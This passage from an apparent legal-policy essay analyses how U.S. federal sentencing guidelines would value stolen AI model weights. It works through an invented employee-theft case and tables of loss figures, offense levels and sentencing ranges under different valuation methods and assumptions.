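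Assessments that the developer wrote before the theft would help show how dangerous the stolen material is and whether the defendant knew about the danger. An expert can't easily exaggerate the danger afterward if the company has already described it to regulators or customers. For example, a developer that had rated the risk of weapons misuse as low would have little credibility if it later argued that the risk was high. An employee who worked on the assessment also can't plausibly deny knowing about the danger, though a courier who carried a drive might be able to.

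On balance, judges should treat the danger as a reason for a longer sentence and keep it out of the loss figure. They can then explain which risk they mean, why this defendant should have foreseen it, and why the increases already applied don't cover it. An appeals court can review those reasons much more easily than a probability that nobody can check.

The drawback is that two judges may treat the same theft very differently. A fixed increase would be more consistent, and Congress has prompted one before. After a 2012 law required the Commission to review its penalties for economic espionage, the Commission added a 2-level increase for sending secrets abroad and raised the increase for benefiting a foreign government from 2 levels to 4. A similar increase for dangerous AI models would need a definition of "dangerous", and a definition based on what a model can do could be out of date within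 a year if free models gained the same abilities.

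## One theft of model weights valued by each method

The measures are easier to compare on a single set of facts. The case below is invented, including every dollar amount in it.

An employee copies the weights of an AI developer's best model to a personal drive six months after its release. A jury convicts the employee of one count of trade secret theft under §1832, and a judge sentences them two years after the copying. The employee has no criminal record. The amounts are:

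- $400 million for the final training run
- $2 billion for full development, including experiments and staff
- $300 million for a one-year, non-exclusive license to the weights at the time of the theft
- $250 million for the thief to train an equally good model at that time
- $20 million for the thief to adapt an open-weight model instead
- $3 million that the developer spent on its response to the theft

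These figures can be consistent even where they seem to conflict. A buyer might pay $300 million for a license when training costs only $250 million, because the license provides a working model immediately and a training run can fail. The $20 million figure makes sense if the adapted model would have been good enough for the thief but not for a buyer who would pay $300 million.

A court that uses the developer's spending also has to choose a valuation date, because the model gets cheaper to recreate over time. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops to about 28 percent of the original after six months, so the $2 billion becomes about $555 million at the theft and the $400 million becomes about $111 million. By the sentencing, two years after the theft, the figures are about $3.3 million and $656,000.

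### From dollars to months

Each figure adds levels to the base level of 6. For an employee like this one, abusing a position of trust adds 2 levels and having no criminal history points usually removes 2, so the two adjustments usually cancel out. The months come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), which the Commission left unchanged when it raised the loss amounts in 2026. The example assumes that the 2026 loss table still applies at sentencing.

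The U.S. Code limits the prison term for one count to ten years, or 120 months. If the whole range is above that, the recommended sentence becomes 120 months. The table shows the result if a court accepted each figure alone as the loss.

| Measure | Figure | Levels added | Range in months | Range on one count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full development cost, as spent | $2 billion | 30 | 188–235 | 120 |
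| Full development cost, discounted to the theft | $555 million | 28 | 151–188 | 120 |
| Final training run, as spent | $400 million | 28 | 151–188 | 120 |
| One-year license | $300 million | 26 | 121–151 | 120 |
| Avoided cost, training an equal model | $250 million | 26 | 121–151 | 120 |
| Final training run, discounted to the theft | $111 million | 24 | 97–121 | 97–120 |
| Avoided cost, adapting an open model | $20 million | 20 | 63–78 | 63–78 |
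| Full development cost, discounted to sentencing | $3.3 million | 16 | 41–51 | 41–51 |
| Response costs | $3 million | 16 | 41–51 | 41–51 |
| Final training run, discounted to sentencing | $656,000 | 12 | 27–33 | 27–33 |

The top five figures differ by a factor of eight but lead to the same recommended sentence. Expert evidence that the loss was $2 billion rather than $250 million would not lengthen it. Even without the ten-year limit, the largest figure would not need to be precise, because the recommended range would be 188 to 235 months whether the development cost was $1 billion or $20 billion.

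Small differences in loss matter much more at the bottom of the table. If the developer spent $1.1 million of its $3 million response on preparing evidence for prosecutors, which the guideline excludes, the remaining $1.9 million would add 14 levels instead of 16. The range would drop to 33 to 41 months, with the bottom 8 months lower than before. By contrast, the $1.6 billion difference between the cost of full development and the cost of the final training run doesn't change the range.

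A guilty plea would make the higher loss figures matter somewhat more. It usually lowers the offense level by 3, which brings some sentencing ranges back below the statutory maximum. The range is then 87 to 108 months for a $250 million loss and 108 to 120 months for a $400 million loss, but a $2 billion loss still gives 120 months. Most federal defendants plead guilty, so lawyers negotiating a plea have a reason to argue about whether the loss is above $350 million, where it adds 28 levels instead of 26.

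If the employee took the training code as well as the weights, prosecutors might charge two thefts, as they charged Linwei Ding with seven. The second count would raise the maximum sentence to 240 months, high enough for the full range of 188 to 235 months that a $2 billion loss would produce. It would not raise the offense level by itself, because under the multiple-count rules that the U.S. Sentencing Commission rewrote in 2026, a judge still calculates one level from all the conduct together.

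The range is only the starting point for the sentence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*. A judge who thinks ten years is too long for copying a file that nobody used can give a shorter sentence, whatever the loss.

### If prosecutors can't prove intent

So far the employee has copied a file to a personal drive and done nothing else with it. Under the reasoning in *Xue*, that isn't enough to show that the employee wanted the developer to lose money, so most of the table becomes irrelevant.

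The court can't use development cost or the license price because both would measure intended loss, and there is none here. It also can't use the thief's savings, which are a gain, because it can estimate the loss from the developer's $3 million of invoices. If the court rejects the invoices, it finds no loss and still can't use gain.

That leaves two likely results. If the response costs were reasonably foreseeable and none of the money went toward helping prosecutors, the loss is $3 million and the sentencing range is 41 to 51 months. If the costs don't count, the loss is zero, the offense level stays at 6, and the range is 0 to 6 months, for which the guidelines allow probation.

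MLex reported that Ding's lawyers asked for the second result. A developer that expects the same request should keep careful records of its response to the theft, because the few million dollars it spends on ordinary security work could be the only loss it can prove.

### If a rival service takes customers

Now suppose the employee starts a company that sells access to the stolen model. By the time a court shuts the company down, the developer has lost $80 million in profit. Prosecutors no longer need to prove that the employee meant to cause a loss, because this is actual loss and the employee should have foreseen it. With the response costs, the total is $83 million. That adds 22 levels, for a sentencing range of 78 to 97 months.

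This total is just below a threshold in the loss table. If the developer's expert had estimated the lost profit about 9 percent higher, the loss would have passed $90 million and the range would have become 97 to 120 months. So both sides would have good reason to argue over how many of the rival's customers would otherwise have paid the developer.

If investigators had caught the employee before the launch and found a detailed business plan to take $80 million of the developer's profit, the plan would support an intended loss of $80 million, which also adds 22 levels. The $2 billion development cost would be irrelevant in either case, since the employee neither caused nor planned a loss of that size.

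Comparison with the first table shows a problem with using development cost to measure loss. A thief who took $80 million from the developer gets 78 to 97 months. If a court accepted the cost of the final training run as the loss, a thief who never used the copy would get 120 months, even though the developer lost almost nothing. Requiring proof of intent prevents some of these results but not all, because a court that finds a thief meant to cause a large loss may still choose a measure that assigns a larger loss to the failed plan than to a successful one.

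Whether the avoided cost is $250 million or $20 million matters much more to the company than to the employee. If a court convicted the company, the maximum fine would be three times the cost it avoided: $750 million if it would otherwise have trained its own model, or $60 million if it would have adapted an open one.

In a civil suit, a court that allowed both lost profits and avoided costs, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Motorola*, could award $330 million or $100 million. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court could triple the award to $990 million or $300 million.

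### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the employee's messages show a plan to publish the weights and so wipe out the developer's income from the model, but investigators recover the copy first. The judge must estimate the loss the employee intended, and uses $111 million, the cost of repeating the final training run at the date of the theft.

That is a rough proxy, since repeating the run wouldn't restore the developer's secrecy. But it is a plausible middle figure, low enough that the ten-year limit doesn't hide the effect of every change. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

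| What changes | Loss | Levels added | Range on one count, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $111 million | 24 | 97–120 |
| Prosecutors can't prove intent | $3 million | 16 | 41–51 |
| The court uses full development cost | $555 million | 28 | 120 |
| The court uses the license price | $300 million | 26 | 120 |
| The court limits the value to the cost of adapting an open model | $20 million | 20 | 63–78 |
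| The court uses the original cost of the run, with no discount | $400 million | 28 | 120 |
| The court values the weights at sentencing | $3 million | 16 | 41–51 |
| The theft happens a year after release | $31 million | 20 | 63–78 |
| The cost falls 40 percent a year instead of 13-fold | $310 million | 26 | 120 |
| The final run cost 25 percent more | $139 million | 24 | 97–120 |
| The developer's response cost twice as much | $111 million | 24 | 97–120 |

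Intent has the largest effect of the issues likely to be disputed in court. Without it, the bottom of the range falls from 97 months to 41, or to zero if the response costs don't count either.

Valuing the weights as of the sentencing date has the same effect. The training run would be worth only $656,000, but the guideline uses the greater of intended and actual loss, so the $3 million spent on the response becomes the loss. Courts seldom have reason to use the later date, so this change threatens prosecutors less than it seems to.

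The date of the theft is harder to dispute, and it substantially affects the recommended sentence. If the employee had copied the same weights on release day, the figure would have been $400 million and the recommendation 120 months. A year after release, the recommendation would have been 63 to 78 months. The defense can fairly argue that an older model is worth less, but prosecutors are likely to challenge the 13-fold rate as too fast. At Zhu's rate of 40 percent a year, the weights would lose less than a quarter of their value in six months.

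Valuing the weights at the license price or the full development cost raises the sentencing range to the statutory maximum. Valuing them at the cost of adapting an open model lowers the bottom of the range by 34 months, if the defense can persuade the court that buyers would have accepted the adapted model as a substitute. That would be difficult on these facts, because the $300 million license price suggests that some buyers wouldn't have.

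Disputes about the cost of the training run matter much less. With six months of discounting at the 13-fold rate, any original cost between about $325 million and $720 million adds the same 24 levels. Estimates based on cloud rental prices and on amortized hardware could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, and the judge might not need to choose between them.
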